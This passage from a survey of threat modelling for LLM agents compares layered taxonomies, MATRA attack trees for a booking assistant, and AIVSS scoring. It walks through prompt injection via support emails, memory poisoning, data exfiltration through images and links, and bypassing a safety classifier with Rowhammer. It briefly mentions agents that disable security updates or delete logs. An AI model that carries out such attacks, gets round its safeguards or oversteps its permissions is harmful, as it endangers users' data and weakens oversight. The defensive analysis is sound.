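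Chu also states this idea as a proposition. Let Rᵢ be the kind of data in which attacks on layer i appear, such as stored memories or tool results. Suppose a defence d reads only Rᵢ, an attack a appears only in Rⱼ, and the two kinds of data don't overlap. Then:

P(detecting a with d in place) = P(detecting a without d)

The proposition follows directly from the assumptions, but real attacks seldom stay in one layer. In one of Chu's examples, a customer sends a support agent a PDF with a hidden instruction. The agent saves a false rule about refunds to its memory, and six weeks later it approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. A filter on incoming documents might have caught the instruction before the agent saved the rule. The proposition is a fair warning against relying on a single check, but it doesn't mean a defence in one layer is useless against damage in another.

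Chu also goes too far in claiming that every attack in the tool execution layer happens because tool results enter the context without any mark of how far to trust them. This explains indirect prompt injection well, but the layer also includes studies where attackers use their own agent, such as one in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of known software flaws. Labelling tool results would not have prevented that. Labels also don't help much when the model ignores them, as GPT-5.4 often did in the memory tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

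### When an attack takes effect

Chu adds a second dimension, which is the time between planting an attack and the harm it causes:

- **T1:** the harm follows immediately, in the same call to the model.
- **T2:** it comes later in the same session.
- **T3:** it comes in a later session, as with a poisoned memory.
- **T4:** sessions set no limit. A backdoor in the model may wait for its trigger indefinitely, or the agent's behaviour may drift over hundreds of sessions without any single malicious input.

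The time class affects which defences can work, because a monitor that examines one session at a time has a good chance only against the first two classes.

Seven layers and four time classes make a grid with 28 cells. The 116 papers give 144 entries because some belong in more than one cell. Only nine entries, or 6.3%, concern slow attacks (T3 or T4) on the top three layers, although these attacks cover six of the 28 cells.

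Chu argues that researchers are neglecting the most severe threats. The number of papers on these threats is clearly low, but the claim about severity is weaker. One of the three examples, the corruption of long-term memory, is in LASM's memory layer, outside the neglected region. Chu also classified all the papers alone and does not claim that any cell count is accurate to better than one paper.

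The survey found no published defence for seven of the cells and reports documented attacks in three of them. The number of cells with attacks must be higher, because the other four include slow attacks on the foundation model, for which Chu lists six papers, among them a benchmark of eight ways to plant a backdoor.

None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that take effect in a later session. Researchers have since filled part of this gap with work such as MemoryDojo and MemHarmBench, which test how a poisoned memory affects later sessions.

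### Below the application

LASM leaves out the physical security of hardware, and MAESTRO puts all the machines in one layer. In their 2024 review of compound AI systems, Banerjee and colleagues go into more detail about what is underneath an AI application. They use three layers:

- **Application:** the models, the knowledge database and the tools.
- **Software:** the frameworks, code libraries and drivers that the application needs.
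- **Hardware:** processors, memory chips and network equipment.

Many attacks on the lower layers work only for someone who already has considerable access. The review therefore sorts attackers into four levels.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Where this is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Remote software | Send requests to the system | A service that anyone can use over the internet |
| Privileged software | Control the operating system or other trusted software | A dishonest administrator at a cloud company |
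| Digital hardware | Take measurements from the hardware while the system runs | A public cloud where customers share machines |
| Physical hardware | Handle the machine and connect equipment to it | A device in the attacker's possession |

These levels help an analyst rule out attacks. For example, measuring a chip's power consumption can reveal information about a model, but an attacker who can only send prompts can't take that measurement. Missing access doesn't always rule out an attack, though, because Banerjee and colleagues argue that an attacker can make up for it by combining weaknesses. In their illustration, a remote attacker with no direct access to the hardware uses prompt injection to trigger a bug in a software library. The bug makes the computer read the same part of its memory repeatedly, which can change the contents of neighbouring memory cells, a hardware fault called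 Rowhammer. If those cells hold part of the model, its answers may change.

*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a method for testing a system. The analyst describes the system, the attacker's goal and the attacker's access. Cascade then searches a collection of known weaknesses for one, or a combination, that achieves the goal. The collection includes 100 research papers on attacks against models, 100 published software flaws, and hardware attacks.

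In their main demonstration, Banerjee and colleagues attacked a system with two protections. One component rewrites each request to remove suspicious wording, and a separate model blocks harmful requests. The researchers used a software flaw to bypass the first and a Rowhammer fault to change the second's decision, so a harmful request reached the main model unaltered. In a second attack, they changed the knowledge database so that an agent sent users' private data to a malicious application.

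The first attack requires a lot of access, because the attacker needs both an unpatched flaw in the right component and a way to disturb the memory of the machine that runs the blocking model. *Cascade* distinguishes remote, privileged and hardware attackers, and the second half of this attack needs hardware capabilities. An attacker can start at a lower level and work upwards, but each extra step can fail. The demonstration shows that such combinations are possible, though not that they are common, which is a good reason not to treat a blocking model as infallible.

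*Cascade* may also underestimate what a remote attacker can do. It assumes that files added by a remote attacker can't affect other users, and that only attackers with administrator rights can carry out indirect prompt injection through the knowledge database. EchoLeak needed only an email from outside the company, because Copilot searched the mailbox that received it. An analyst who copied *Cascade*'s access levels without checking how documents get into the database could rate that attack as far more difficult than it is.

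How much of this matters depends on who runs the machines. The booking developer can't do anything about the hardware Claude runs on, but can keep the workstation's software up to date.

### Two lists without layers

OWASP chose not to use a formal method in version 1.1 of its guide, from December 2025, because it worried that formal methods put off newcomers and wanted to concentrate on threats that are new or different in agents. The guide points readers to MAESTRO, which also covers older software and machine learning threats.

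The guide instead starts from a reference architecture, a general drawing of the parts that most agents have. From this it identifies 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. (These numbers have nothing to do with Chu's time classes.)

Readers of the guide find the relevant threats by answering questions about their own agent. If the agent decides its own steps, they should consider manipulated goals, deceptive behaviour and untraceable actions. If it relies on stored memory, they should consider memory poisoning and false information that the agent keeps reinforcing. A developer whose agent has no memory can skip the memory threats, which makes the guide quicker to use than a full set of layers.

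The list also includes threats to the people around the agent, such as T10, the overloading of human reviewers. ATFAA also covers this threat, but MAESTRO's layers have no entry for it, probably because a reviewer isn't a component that anyone would assign to a layer.

OWASP chose to leave general threats out of this guide, so a team that uses only this guide will have gaps in its threat model. For the security of retrieval stores, the guide refers readers to OWASP's list for language model applications. It isn't entirely consistent about supply chains. One passage explains why they don't need a new entry, but T17 is "Supply Chain Compromise".

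MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of a guide to using the framework, combines the two approaches. It includes the 15 threats from an earlier version of OWASP's list and adds its own, numbered T16 to T47. OWASP has since added its own T16 and T17, so "T16" now refers to different threats in the two documents. The taxonomy also describes 12 further threats as blind spots, 11 of which affect more than one layer. An analyst who checked only the separate layer lists could therefore miss many of the recent threats.

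The second list comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance from six national cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It sorts risks into five groups.

| Group | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, which lets an attacker approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and never again |
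| Behaviour | An agent that should keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | One agent makes up an answer, and the other agents accept it as true |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one made the mistake |

The groups describe what goes wrong, so one incident can belong to several of them. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to delete the firewall logs, and the agent complies because it has permission. The guidance classes this as a behaviour risk, but it would fit just as well under privilege because the agent's permissions are excessive.

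A manager deciding whether to use an agent would probably find these five groups more useful than 50 technical threats. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. That would rule out the booking assistant, which has access to customer records and invoices.

The groups are less useful for finding threats in a particular system, and the agencies don't offer them for that purpose. For threat modelling, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. To study how components interact, it suggests System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use to examine a whole system, including the people in it.

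### Where each scheme puts memory poisoning

The schemes place memory poisoning very differently, and two of them never name it.

| Scheme | Where memory poisoning belongs |
|---|---|
| MAESTRO (2025) | Not named. The closest entries are altered data and compromised retrieval, in data operations |
| Network-monitoring study | Foundation model in one place and agent framework in another. The test with the history file counts as knowledge base poisoning, in data operations |
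| LASM | The memory layer, usually with an effect in a later session |
| 2024 review of compound AI | The application layer, as damage to the knowledge database |
| *Cascade* | A violation of integrity |
| OWASP | T1, under the question about stored memory |
| MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* | OWASP's T1, plus a separate entry for false memories from other agents, in data operations and the agent ecosystem |
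| Six-agency guidance | Not named. The closest entries are poisoned training data (behaviour) and "poisoned environments" (structural) |

The layer where memory poisoning is placed affects which defence comes to mind first. If it counts as altered data, the obvious response is to control who can edit the files. That would have stopped the Texas researchers, who edited the history file directly. It wouldn't protect the booking assistant from a customer's email, because OpenClaw writes the notes itself and has full permission to.

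LASM leads to a more suitable defence. Since the harm usually comes in a later session, Chu recommends recording where each memory came from and checking memories across sessions. OWASP gives similar advice without dividing the system into layers, and also suggests keeping snapshots of the memory so the owner can restore an earlier version.

A team using MAESTRO could still find the threat by following the customer's email from the agent ecosystem, through OpenClaw, into the memory files. Because that path crosses three layers, the team would have to do the cross-layer step properly, and the framework gives much less help with that step than with the seven lists.

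## Building an attack tree for one deployed agent

A developer who has followed a customer's email through the booking assistant knows one way to attack it, but not whether to deal with that attack first. In MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment), the analyst first decides which outcomes would hurt the business most, then builds an attack tree under each one and scores it. Van hamme and colleagues adapted the method from a general guide to risk assessment by NIST, the US standards institute, and applied it to the booking assistant in four stages: system analysis, impact assessment, attack trees and risk scoring.

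### From the diagram to nine harms

In the first stage, the analyst collects the architecture documents, source code and settings, and draws a data flow diagram. The analyst uses the diagram to identify the seven assets, including the production database and the access credentials. In the third stage, the analyst uses the diagram again to look for places where an attack could enter.

The second stage is mostly a conversation with whoever owns the system. For each asset, the analyst asks how much the business would suffer if a given threat source compromised its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The answer is one of three grades:

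- **Low:** limited disruption or loss, with a quick recovery.
- **Moderate:** noticeable disruption or loss, and recovery takes effort and extra resources.
- **High:** major disruption or loss, and recovery is slow or even impossible.

Seven assets with three properties each make 21 combinations. In the booking case, 12 of these have a rating and the other nine don't apply. Van hamme and colleagues derived nine impact scenarios from the 12 ratings.

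| Asset | Harm | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | An attacker obtains access keys | High |
| Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts | High |
| Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| Memory | An attacker poisons the long-term memory | Moderate |
| Production database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
| Production database | Customer and booking records leak | High |
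| Agent application | A changed setting weakens the security controls | High |
| Production database | Booking or invoice records become corrupted | High |
| Customers | Messages from the agent trick customers into giving up passwords | High |

Eight of the nine are High, so impact does very little to rank them, and the ranking has to come from likelihood.

Two of the 12 rated combinations have no scenario. One is the availability of the agent itself, which is rated only Moderate. The other is the integrity of the workspace files, which is rated High when the cause is an attacker. Someone who hijacked the agent could alter the source code in those files and so change the product that every customer uses. Van hamme and colleagues don't explain the omission, and a team that copied their list of nine scenarios would not build a tree for tampering with the source code.

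### Choosing the threat sources

A threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm. NIST's list runs from individual outsiders to nation states and includes accidents. MATRA keeps only the sources with a believable motive and a realistic way to reach the system, which for the booking assistant leaves four:

- **A malicious customer**, with low technical capability, who can write to the support inbox like anyone else.
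- **A competitor**, with moderate capability, who wants the customer database or the source code and may use email or a poisoned web page.
- **An opportunistic outsider**, with low to moderate capability, who leaves instructions on web pages and waits for an agent to read them.
- **An accident**, such as a faulty command that the model writes in response to an ordinary request.

Accidents belong on the list because the agent runs its commands without human approval. Serious corruption of records usually required an attacker in older systems, but here the model can cause it on its own during normal use. Van hamme and colleagues want analysts to examine that possibility as carefully as an attack.

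The four threat sources in the MATRA exercise don't include suppliers, although NIST's list does. The booking assistant's email connection is a plugin from the OpenClaw community, much like the Postmark package that secretly copied its users' emails. In OpenClaw's own threat model, malicious skills have a High likelihood and a Critical impact, tied with direct prompt injection at the top of the ranking. A developer who repeats the MATRA exercise at home should probably add the plugin's author as a fifth source.

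### The four levels of the tree

MATRA's trees have fixed levels, whereas Schneier's safe could branch in any way the analyst liked.

1. The **impact scenario** is the root, for example the leak of customer records.
2. **Objectives** are what an attacker must achieve to cause it. In the booking case every scenario has two, and both must succeed.
3. **Techniques** are general methods of achieving an objective, such as indirect prompt injection.
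4. **Vectors** are those methods in this particular system, such as an injection through a support email.

An attacker has two objectives. The first is always to manipulate the model's behaviour. The second depends on the security property at stake, and is to extract data (confidentiality), carry out an unauthorised action (integrity) or use up resources (availability). In the trees for accidents, unexpected behaviour by the model replaces manipulation.

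The analyst takes techniques from public catalogues such as OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS, and takes from the data flow diagram only the vectors relevant to the scenario. For example, a tree about corrupted invoices does not include ways of sending data out. This keeps the trees small and means that two companies using the same catalogue will end up with different trees.

### From a vector to a score

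The scoring starts with each vector and works up to the root. Van hamme and colleagues first compare the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires. They call the result capability fit. It is High if the attacker has at least the required skill, Moderate if the attacker falls one grade short and Low if the gap is two grades. They then estimate the residual likelihood, which is the chance that the vector still works given the protections in place. A table combines the two:

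| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

The rest takes three lines:

- L(objective) = the highest L(vector) under that objective
- L(scenario) = the lowest L(objective) in the scenario
- Risk = L(scenario) × impact

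As with Schneier's OR and AND nodes, the attacker can choose among the vectors but needs every objective, so the hardest objective holds the attack back. With Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, the last line gives the risk matrix:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very High (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
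| Low | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

A fixed matrix is worth printing even if it looks simple, because without one, threats with the same likelihood and impact can get different risk levels. In OpenClaw's threat model, which has no fixed matrix, two threats both have a High likelihood and a Medium impact, but one has a High risk level and the other a Medium one. Two others share a Medium likelihood and a Critical impact, and their risk levels also differ. There may be good reasons for this, but a reader can't work them out from the ratings.

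### A customer who wants other customers' records

Van hamme and colleagues work through the leak of customer records in most detail, with the malicious customer as the threat source. The attack would go like this:

1. The customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment.
2. The agent reads the email as part of its normal work, and the model follows the instructions.
3. The agent uses the shell to look up other customers' records in the production database.
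4. The agent sends the records out of the system.

All of this can happen in one agent turn, so the developer may have no chance to step in. The impact is High, mainly because leaking personal data has legal consequences.

The tree has two objectives, manipulation of the model and exfiltration. In the default setup both are High, so the lower of the two is also High, and 3 × 3 gives the maximum risk of 9.

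The obvious protection is to switch on the sandbox. Shell commands then run in a container, which according to OpenClaw's documentation has no network connection unless the developer adds one. Van hamme and colleagues rate the residual likelihood of each way out with the container in place:

| Way out for the records | Residual likelihood with the container |
|---|---|
| A shell command that sends them over the network | Low |
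| An email from the agent | High |
| An image in the agent's Telegram reply, which loads automatically | High |
| A link in the agent's Telegram reply, which the developer has to click | Moderate |

The container closes one exfiltration route, but email still works because the messaging tool runs outside the container, and the image carries the records out as in EchoLeak. MATRA uses the highest-rated vector, so exfiltration stays High and the risk stays at 9.

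To reduce the risk, Van hamme and colleagues add a list of allowed email recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites web addresses containing encoded data before the agent's replies reach Telegram. They now rate every route for getting data out as Low, so the scenario's likelihood is Low and the risk falls to 3.

Injection stays rated High throughout. The agent is supposed to read customers' emails, so the developer can't block them without giving up support, and existing defences don't stop injections reliably enough to lower the rating. The rating shouldn't be read as the chance that a single email succeeds, which is small against the best recent models. But a customer can write again, and MATRA's scale doesn't specify a number of attempts or a period of time.

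Because injection is rated High, the score depends only on the exfiltration objective. This fits the main recommendation of Van hamme and colleagues, which is to limit what a hijacked agent can do and rely less on detecting injections.

### Ways out that remain

The drop from 9 to 3 looks too large for this attacker, who is a customer. A support agent has to answer customers, so the list of allowed recipients must include their addresses, and a reply to the attacker containing other people's records would go through. OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)*, a page of the project's threat model, recommends confirming new recipients, which has the same weakness when the attacker has written before. A stronger control would let the agent look up only the customer whose email it is answering, so that other customers' records never enter the context.

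The browser also runs outside the container. It is another gap because neither of the two added controls restricts which pages it may open. For a similar tool that fetches web pages, OpenClaw rates the remaining risk as High because the tool can contact any outside address, and recommends a list of allowed addresses.

The rating for links is also doubtful. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that messaging apps often fetch a link preview as soon as a message arrives, which sends the data without a click. It also reports that OpenClaw with Telegram is exposed by default. The score of 9 doesn't change, because the image route is already High, but link previews would matter to a developer who removed only the images and trusted people not to click on the links.

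The container has no network connection, so a shell command inside it should have trouble reaching the production database. If the command couldn't reach it, the attack would fail at step 3, but the agent couldn't do its ordinary work either. Van hamme and colleagues say that the database must remain accessible, but not how the container reaches it. The developer would presumably have to open a special route, and how much the container blocks would depend on what that route allows.

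A sandbox can be worth having even when it doesn't affect the score. The score, which was 9 before and after the change, reflects only the easiest route to one particular harm. OpenClaw describes its sandbox as imperfect but a real limit on which files and processes the agent can access.

### Heavy queries and a missing condition

The production database also appears in two scenarios that don't involve theft. In one, a competitor puts instructions on a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a database query that pairs every booking with every other. With 100,000 bookings, the query would produce 10 billion pairs. The website and the payment software then stop working.

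Injection is High and so is the use of resources, which again gives a risk of 9. Van hamme and colleagues propose three limits:

- The database stops any query that runs for too long.
- Software estimates the cost of a query before running it and rejects expensive ones.
- A cap on connections prevents the agent from opening too many at once.

With these in place, they rate the resource objective as Low, and the risk drops to 3. The cap would have to apply to the agent's own account, because with only a server-wide cap the agent could use up the connections that the website needs.

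The other scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The model writes a valid command but leaves out the unpaid condition, so the agent cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid ones. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

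For this to happen, the model has to write a wrong command and the command has to change the data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the chance of the wrong command as Moderate. The chance that it changes the data is High because the agent can write to the database freely. The lower value is Moderate, so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6.

Their main remedy, a read-only database account, reduces the second objective to Low and the risk to 3. But the developer had asked for a change to the data, which the agent can't make with that account. Another of their suggestions suits this request better. The agent runs the command provisionally, and a person confirms the result before the database makes it permanent. A confirmation that showed how many bookings would change, and how many of those were paid, would probably expose the mistake.

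The read-only account also works only if the agent has no other way to access the database, so the developer would have to move or replace the database credentials in the workspace's settings file, which the agent can read.

| Scenario | Threat source | Default risk | Controls | Risk with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak | Malicious customer | 9 | Container without a network connection | 9 |
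| Customer records leak | Malicious customer | 9 | Allowed recipients and cleaned replies | 3 |
| Bookings and payments disrupted | Competitor | 9 | Query limits | 3 |
| Records corrupted | Accident | 6 | Read-only account | 3 |

One control can't easily replace another. A read-only account does not protect confidentiality, because an attacker can steal records just by reading them, and the container doesn't help with either of the other two database scenarios. One asset may need a separate defence for each property the developer wants to protect.

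### Where the published scores don't add up

The likelihood table gives Moderate for a vector with High capability fit and Low residual likelihood. In the worked cases, though, a vector counts as Low if a control has blocked it. The table and the cases are consistent only if the blocked vectors had a capability fit below High.

The competitor, with moderate capability, gets a Moderate fit only when a vector requires High skill. That would be a strange rating for pairing every booking with every other booking, which a beginner can do by accident. For the malicious customer to get the same fit, the ways out would have to require Moderate skill, but Van hamme and colleagues write that the attack takes no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message containing instructions. The rating matters because, when impact is High, a Moderate likelihood scores 6 and a Low one scores 3.

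Accidents follow yet another rule. The method's description puts them through the same table, with the chance of the mistake in place of capability fit, so a Moderate chance and a High residual likelihood would give High. The tree for corrupted records gives Moderate instead, and a note there explains that the chance of the mistake sets an upper limit. That limit is sensible, since a command the model never writes can't do any damage, but the table doesn't apply it.

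MATRA also raises the impact of the accident. The assessment rates the impact of database corruption as High if an attacker causes it and Moderate if it happens by accident. MATRA then rates each scenario at the highest level for any source, so the accident goes into the calculation as High. The two ratings may differ because an attacker could choose the most damaging change. If so, it's odd to use the attacker's rating for an accident.

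None of this affects the shape of the trees or the choice of controls. A team that uses MATRA should write down which rule it follows before comparing its scores with the published ones.

### How much the scores can support

All of the likelihoods are expert judgement. Van hamme and colleagues did not attack a running copy of the booking assistant, and the developer who would normally rate the impacts is hypothetical. When they say a control lowers the risk from 9 to 3, they are therefore stating what they expect. They suggest using results from attack tests or logs to improve the ratings, and argue that the three-grade scale limits how much personal opinion can change a score. Each vector has its own rating, so readers can find the ones they disagree with.

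People who know the same software can disagree about its risks. With the container on, Van hamme and colleagues rate the residual likelihood of records being sent out by email as High. OpenClaw rates the remaining risk from unauthorised messages as Medium, because the software has some checks on outgoing messages, though an attacker may get around them. The two scales don't measure quite the same thing, but a developer who read only one of these documents would have a different sense of urgency depending on which one it was.

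To rely less on individual judgement, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) attaches scores from CVSS, a standard system for rating the severity of software flaws, to the nodes of a tree of attacks and defences. It uses the part of CVSS that rates how easy a flaw is to exploit. Using CVSS makes two analysts more likely to agree, but these scores don't measure how likely an attack is, because they don't reflect whether anyone wants to attack this particular business. Analysts also still have to decide how a prompt injection fits into categories designed for ordinary software flaws.

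When the impact is High, the lowest possible score is 3, so 3 is the best result available in the booking case. The scale is coarse, so a control that almost never fails gets the same score as one that barely earned a Low. A developer therefore can't use the score to decide whether a further control is worth adding.

The rule for combining vectors can also understate risk. If an attacker has five independent ways to get data out, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, but taking the highest value gives only 20%. Taking the lowest value across objectives overstates risk. Two independent steps with a 50% chance each both succeed only 25% of the time, but this rule gives 50%. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

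Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that several Moderate vectors can be worse in combination than their score indicates, so they advise also looking at the full attack surface, meaning all the vectors that could work. This would show that the container has blocked one vector even though the score is still 9. But they give no formula for assessing the attack surface, so a team has to decide how many Moderate vectors are too many.

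*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), which builds attack trees for a healthcare system, also scores each risk by its most plausible path, multiplying that path's likelihood by the impact. The agreement suggests that the rule is practical, but both methods leave the other paths out of the score.

The OpenClaw case involves one agent. Van hamme and colleagues expect that systems with several agents may need extra branches for attacks that pass from one agent to another, and they leave privacy to other methods. They also accept that a tree can't contain an attack that the analyst doesn't know about and the catalogues don't list. Because the tree's levels are fixed, the analyst can add a newly published technique under the objectives it serves without starting again.

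### Working upward from the assets

MATRA starts with assets and works down to the weaknesses that could harm them. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of Intel work in the opposite direction, from a security team's existing list of weaknesses to what those weaknesses could do to the AI. They object that methods that start from an attack require the team to go through the whole product again for every new attack.

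The two methods also define assets differently. MATRA's assets are things the business values, such as the booking database. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use eight parts of an AI system: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (the settings for a model and its training), and the criteria and the results of testing and monitoring. The published examples of testing criteria repeat the examples of inputs word for word, which makes them less useful than they should be.

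For each asset, the team records what an attacker could do to it. "Read" and "write" are too crude for this, so there are nine capabilities:

| Property | Capabilities, roughly from strongest to weakest |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Read all of it; read part of it; infer something about it; see whether and how often the system uses it |
| Integrity | Change anything; make limited changes; influence it indirectly; add to it without being able to read it |
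| Availability | Withhold it |

The ability to add text without reading the rest is the most useful of these for agents. An attacker who controls a tool's description can change anything in that description, but can only add text to the model's input as a whole and can't see what the user wrote. That is enough for a prompt injection. A customer who emails the booking assistant has much the same access. An analyst who asks only whether outsiders can read or edit the agent's context might answer no and miss the attack.

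The analysis has two halves that a team can prepare separately:

1. The team lists the capabilities that its known weaknesses would give an attacker over each asset.
2. For each known attack, the team lists the weakest capabilities that would be enough to carry it out.
3. The team compares the two lists. An attack is in scope if the system's weaknesses supply everything it requires.

For example, a backdoor attack on an image filter requires the ability both to add to the training data and to make small changes to the images the filter later checks. When someone publishes a new attack, the team works out its requirements once and compares them with the existing list. The same description also works for other products.

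The approach also covers parts that the team can't inspect. The booking developer, for example, doesn't know how Anthropic trained Claude. MATRA's case study treats the model as something that an email can manipulate. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues would also have the developer write down what an attacker might have done to the model before it arrived, and justify any limits on that, for instance with the supplier's reputation or records of the model's origin. Reputation is weak evidence, but writing the assumption down lets a colleague question it.

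Their agent example is a programming assistant that writes code, builds it and saves the changes. In the attack, the assistant adds one of the company's internal packages to a project but doesn't specify the company's private registry. The build system then downloads a package with the same name that an attacker has published in the public registry. Editing the project file and running the build are normal parts of the assistant's work. The danger becomes clear only when the analyst considers the two capabilities together, so a review of the build environment alone could easily miss it.

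This example and a second one, a company's retrieval system, illustrate the method but don't test it. The conclusion about the retrieval system was that clever wording might get past the prompt filter, which a security team would have suspected anyway. As written, the comparison step checks whether each requirement is met somewhere in the list, but not whether a single attacker could meet them all. For example, a dishonest administrator might have one required capability and an outside customer the other. A careful analyst would catch this, because the accompanying text includes an instruction to distinguish between attackers.

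The method identifies which attacks are possible but has no rule for ranking them, so a long list of results wouldn't help the booking developer decide what to do first. MATRA's scores, though flawed, would point to the outgoing messages and the database account. However, MATRA has no systematic way to trace a newly discovered flaw in OpenClaw to every harm it makes possible. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining the two directions. A solo developer probably has time for only one of them, and should start with the harms.

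## Testing and automating threat models

The doubts about MATRA's scores apply to most threat models, because analysts rarely find out whether their lists and ratings were right. Four tests would help:

- **Completeness.** Does the model contain the threats that matter?
- **Agreement.** Would another analyst produce much the same list and ratings?
- **Validity.** Do attacks with high ratings succeed more often when someone tries them?
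- **Benefit.** Do teams that use the model suffer less harm?

A threat model can pass a test of agreement between analysts and still be incomplete, because two analysts who copy the same catalogue will both miss any threat it leaves out.

Completeness is the hardest quality to measure because nobody has a full list of the real threats to compare against. Researchers use substitutes, such as published attacks, another method's list or flaws discovered later. The study of OpenClaw's code took the last approach, testing its scanning rules on newer security advisories.

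### Which threats researchers have demonstrated

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares the threats that people describe with those that researchers have carried out. It draws on 66 studies from 2022 to 2026, selected by searching six research databases. It excludes attacks on language models unless they involve something specific to agents, such as memory or tool use. It identifies 32 families of threats in these studies.

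They then looked more closely at 22 studies that had attacked a working agent, described the set-up and result in enough detail, and released at least some of their material. They describe each threat with four dimensions, T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩. The table applies these dimensions to two of the 22 studies: AgentDojo, in which an attacker puts instructions in a tool's output, and MAMA, in which one agent extracts personal data from another.

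| Dimension | What it records | AgentDojo | MAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface (S) | The part of the system that the attack affects | Reasoning, tools | Memory and knowledge |
| Boundary (B) | Where the attack enters or spreads | Between agent and tool | Between agents |
| Property (P) | What the attack violates | Integrity of goals and of authorised actions | Confidentiality |
| Architecture (A) | The arrangement in which researchers tested it | One agent | Four to six connected agents |

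STRIDE and the layered models cover much of the first three dimensions. The fourth is the useful addition because it requires an author to state which threats nobody has tested. None of the four records the order of events, so an analyst still has to trace the attacker's path separately.

Of the 22 studies, 16 tested a single agent and 6 tested several agents together. Most of the studies demonstrate prompt injection, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safety rules), memory poisoning or attacks through tools. Attacks that last from one session to the next, or that target human oversight, are much rarer. None of the studies lists overloading human reviewers among its attacks, although both OWASP and ATFAA count it as a threat.

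A threat missing from these studies can still be real. None of them lists a malicious software update, but the postmark-mcp package delivered one to real users. Baek and colleagues caution that the gaps apply to the studies they selected and not to the whole field, and several of the 2026 experiments on memory poisoning did test later sessions.

Only seven of the 22 studies that Baek and colleagues reviewed tested a defence, and they found few tests in which the attacker adapted to it. They included only studies that had released materials, so their review doesn't show how common it is to release them. They list 20 studies as releasing code and eight as releasing evaluation scripts or settings. Even with the code, someone who repeats an experiment may get a different result if the model, the tools or the agent's memory has changed.

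Definitions of a successful attack also differ between studies. Baek and colleagues want researchers to distinguish three levels of success: a change in the model's answer, a change in the agent's plan or action, and a verified effect on the outside world. An analyst who takes a 90% success rate from a study that counts changed answers could greatly overestimate the risk of a data leak.

Results don't transfer easily between arrangements of agents either. AiTM, a study that altered messages between agents, found that agents connected in a chain were particularly vulnerable. MAMA found that chains generally leaked less personal data than most other arrangements. These findings are compatible because the attacks differ, but they mean that a threat model can't treat chains as safe against every attack.

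### How AIVSS calculates a score

OWASP publishes AIVSS, a scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents. It starts with a flaw's CVSS score, from 0 to 10, and adds an amount for what the agent can do. Version 0.8 has four inputs:

- **The CVSS score**, under version 4.0 of that system.
- **Ten factors**, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, work with other agents and self-modification.
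- **A threat multiplier**, which is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- **A mitigation factor**, which is 1.00 for weak protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

The formula has two steps:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

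In one of OWASP's worked examples, a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the retrieval database of a company's public relations agent, which then leaks internal data. The CVSS score is 5.8, or Medium, partly because the attacker needs so much access. The ten factors add up to 7.5, and OWASP assumes a working demonstration and weak protection:

- Uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06
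- AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1.00 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9

That is High, just below the Critical band, which starts at 9.0.

The score is calculated exactly, but from ratings that the assessor has to judge. OWASP gives the agent full marks for self-modification because it retrieves text from the poisoned database. Under OWASP's rubric, only agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write or run code, should get full marks, and retrieval involves none of these. With a zero for that factor, the score would be 8.4. If self-modification kept full marks but unpredictability were rated 1 rather than 0.5, the score would be 9.1 and the flaw would be Critical.

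OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't mean the same as the step from 9 to 10. It tells them to compare severity bands and ignore small differences within a band. This is good advice, but the AIVSS formula itself takes an equally weighted average of ten ratings whose steps are also unequal.

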